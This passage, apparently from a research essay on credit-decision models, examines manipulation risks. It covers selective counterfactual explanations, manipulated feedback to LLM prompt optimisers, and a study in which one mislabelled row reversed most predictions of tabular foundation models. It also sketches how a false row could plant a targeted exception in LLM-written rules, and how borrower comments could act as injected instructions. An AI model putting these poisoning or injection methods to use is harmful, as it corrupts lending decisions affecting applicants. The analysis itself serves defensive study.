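Explanations of opaque models can also be manipulated without false data. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared the changes that several counterfactual algorithms suggested for one refused applicant. One algorithm changed only the bank-account entry, another only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank could choose whichever explanation suited it. Goethals and colleagues write that they see no such problems with transparent models "at the moment".

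That is right for a finished model, but a lender can make a similar choice earlier, when choosing which model to use. Mata and colleagues found thousands of decision lists of similar accuracy for the reoffending data, and whoever picks one also picks the reasons people will hear. Poisoned training data can also influence that choice. A transparent model guarantees that the stated reason is the one it uses, but not that the reason is a good one.

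### Poisoned rows and written rules

Rules that a language model writes as code have the same guarantee once finished, and rules it writes in English come close. The main risk therefore comes during writing, when the language model reads training rows and feedback as text.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, 2025) found that systems in which a language model improves prompts are more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated inputs. Narrative Learning is broadly of this kind, since its overseer rewrites a prompt after seeing scores and mistakes. The scores and mistakes both depend on the recorded labels, so a false label can reach the overseer as an example and as feedback. If the finding carries over to classification rules, the records used for scoring deserve the most careful checking.

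No known study has given deliberately poisoned tabular examples to a rule-writing language model and tested the resulting rules on clean data. The controlled experiments with wrong examples used random or systematic errors rather than errors chosen to cause a particular mistake.

The nearest evidence concerns opaque models that read labelled rows at the moment of prediction. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, took 30 datasets and replaced one row, out of at most 2,400, with an exact copy of the case to be predicted but with the wrong label. Among predictions that had been correct, this single row reversed the following shares:

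| Model | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65% |
| TabICLv2 | 53% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Adding three copies of a case with a false label to the training data reversed the predictions of TabPFN and TabICL for that case almost every time. Copies with the correct label reversed only one prediction in the whole experiment, so the false label caused the changes. Performance on other cases hardly changed, so a lender watching only overall accuracy would not have noticed the reversals.

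An earlier version of TabPFN coped well with random label flips, but those are spread over the whole file, while here the one false row is the closest match to the target. TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows, and in the cases the false row reversed, it received 31% of the vote on average. It also raised the share held by genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%. Genuine duplicates of the target protected it, because a single false copy never outweighed one.

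Logistic regression resisted the attack because every row contributes to the same few weights, so one row in 2,400 barely moves them. Without an attack, though, it was the least accurate of the five. An attacker who controls more rows can still shift it, as happened in the earlier poisoning experiments.

How much one false row affects a written rule may depend on how the rule is produced. A short rule that covers hundreds of borrowers should be about as hard to change with one false row as a logistic regression. But if the procedure tends to write exceptions for wrong examples, as Iterative Hypothesis Refinement does, an attacker can choose whom the exception affects by choosing the false row. CLIPPER is somewhere in between. With 1,000 training rows, its first sample of 100 would have about a one in ten chance of including the false row, but its acceptance test would not reject a rule that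 matched only that row.

Such a rule might at least look strange to a reader, since it would join several exact values with "and" to single out one person. It would also stay the same if someone deleted the false row after the language model had written the rule. With a live table, Alparslan points out, someone can remove the evidence by deleting the false row once the prediction is made.

Text fields add a risk that numerical columns do not. A decision tree treats a borrower's written comment as a value or ignores it, but a language model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. A direct test would therefore need to include both text and numerical columns. It would also need to compare deliberately chosen label changes with the same number of random ones.
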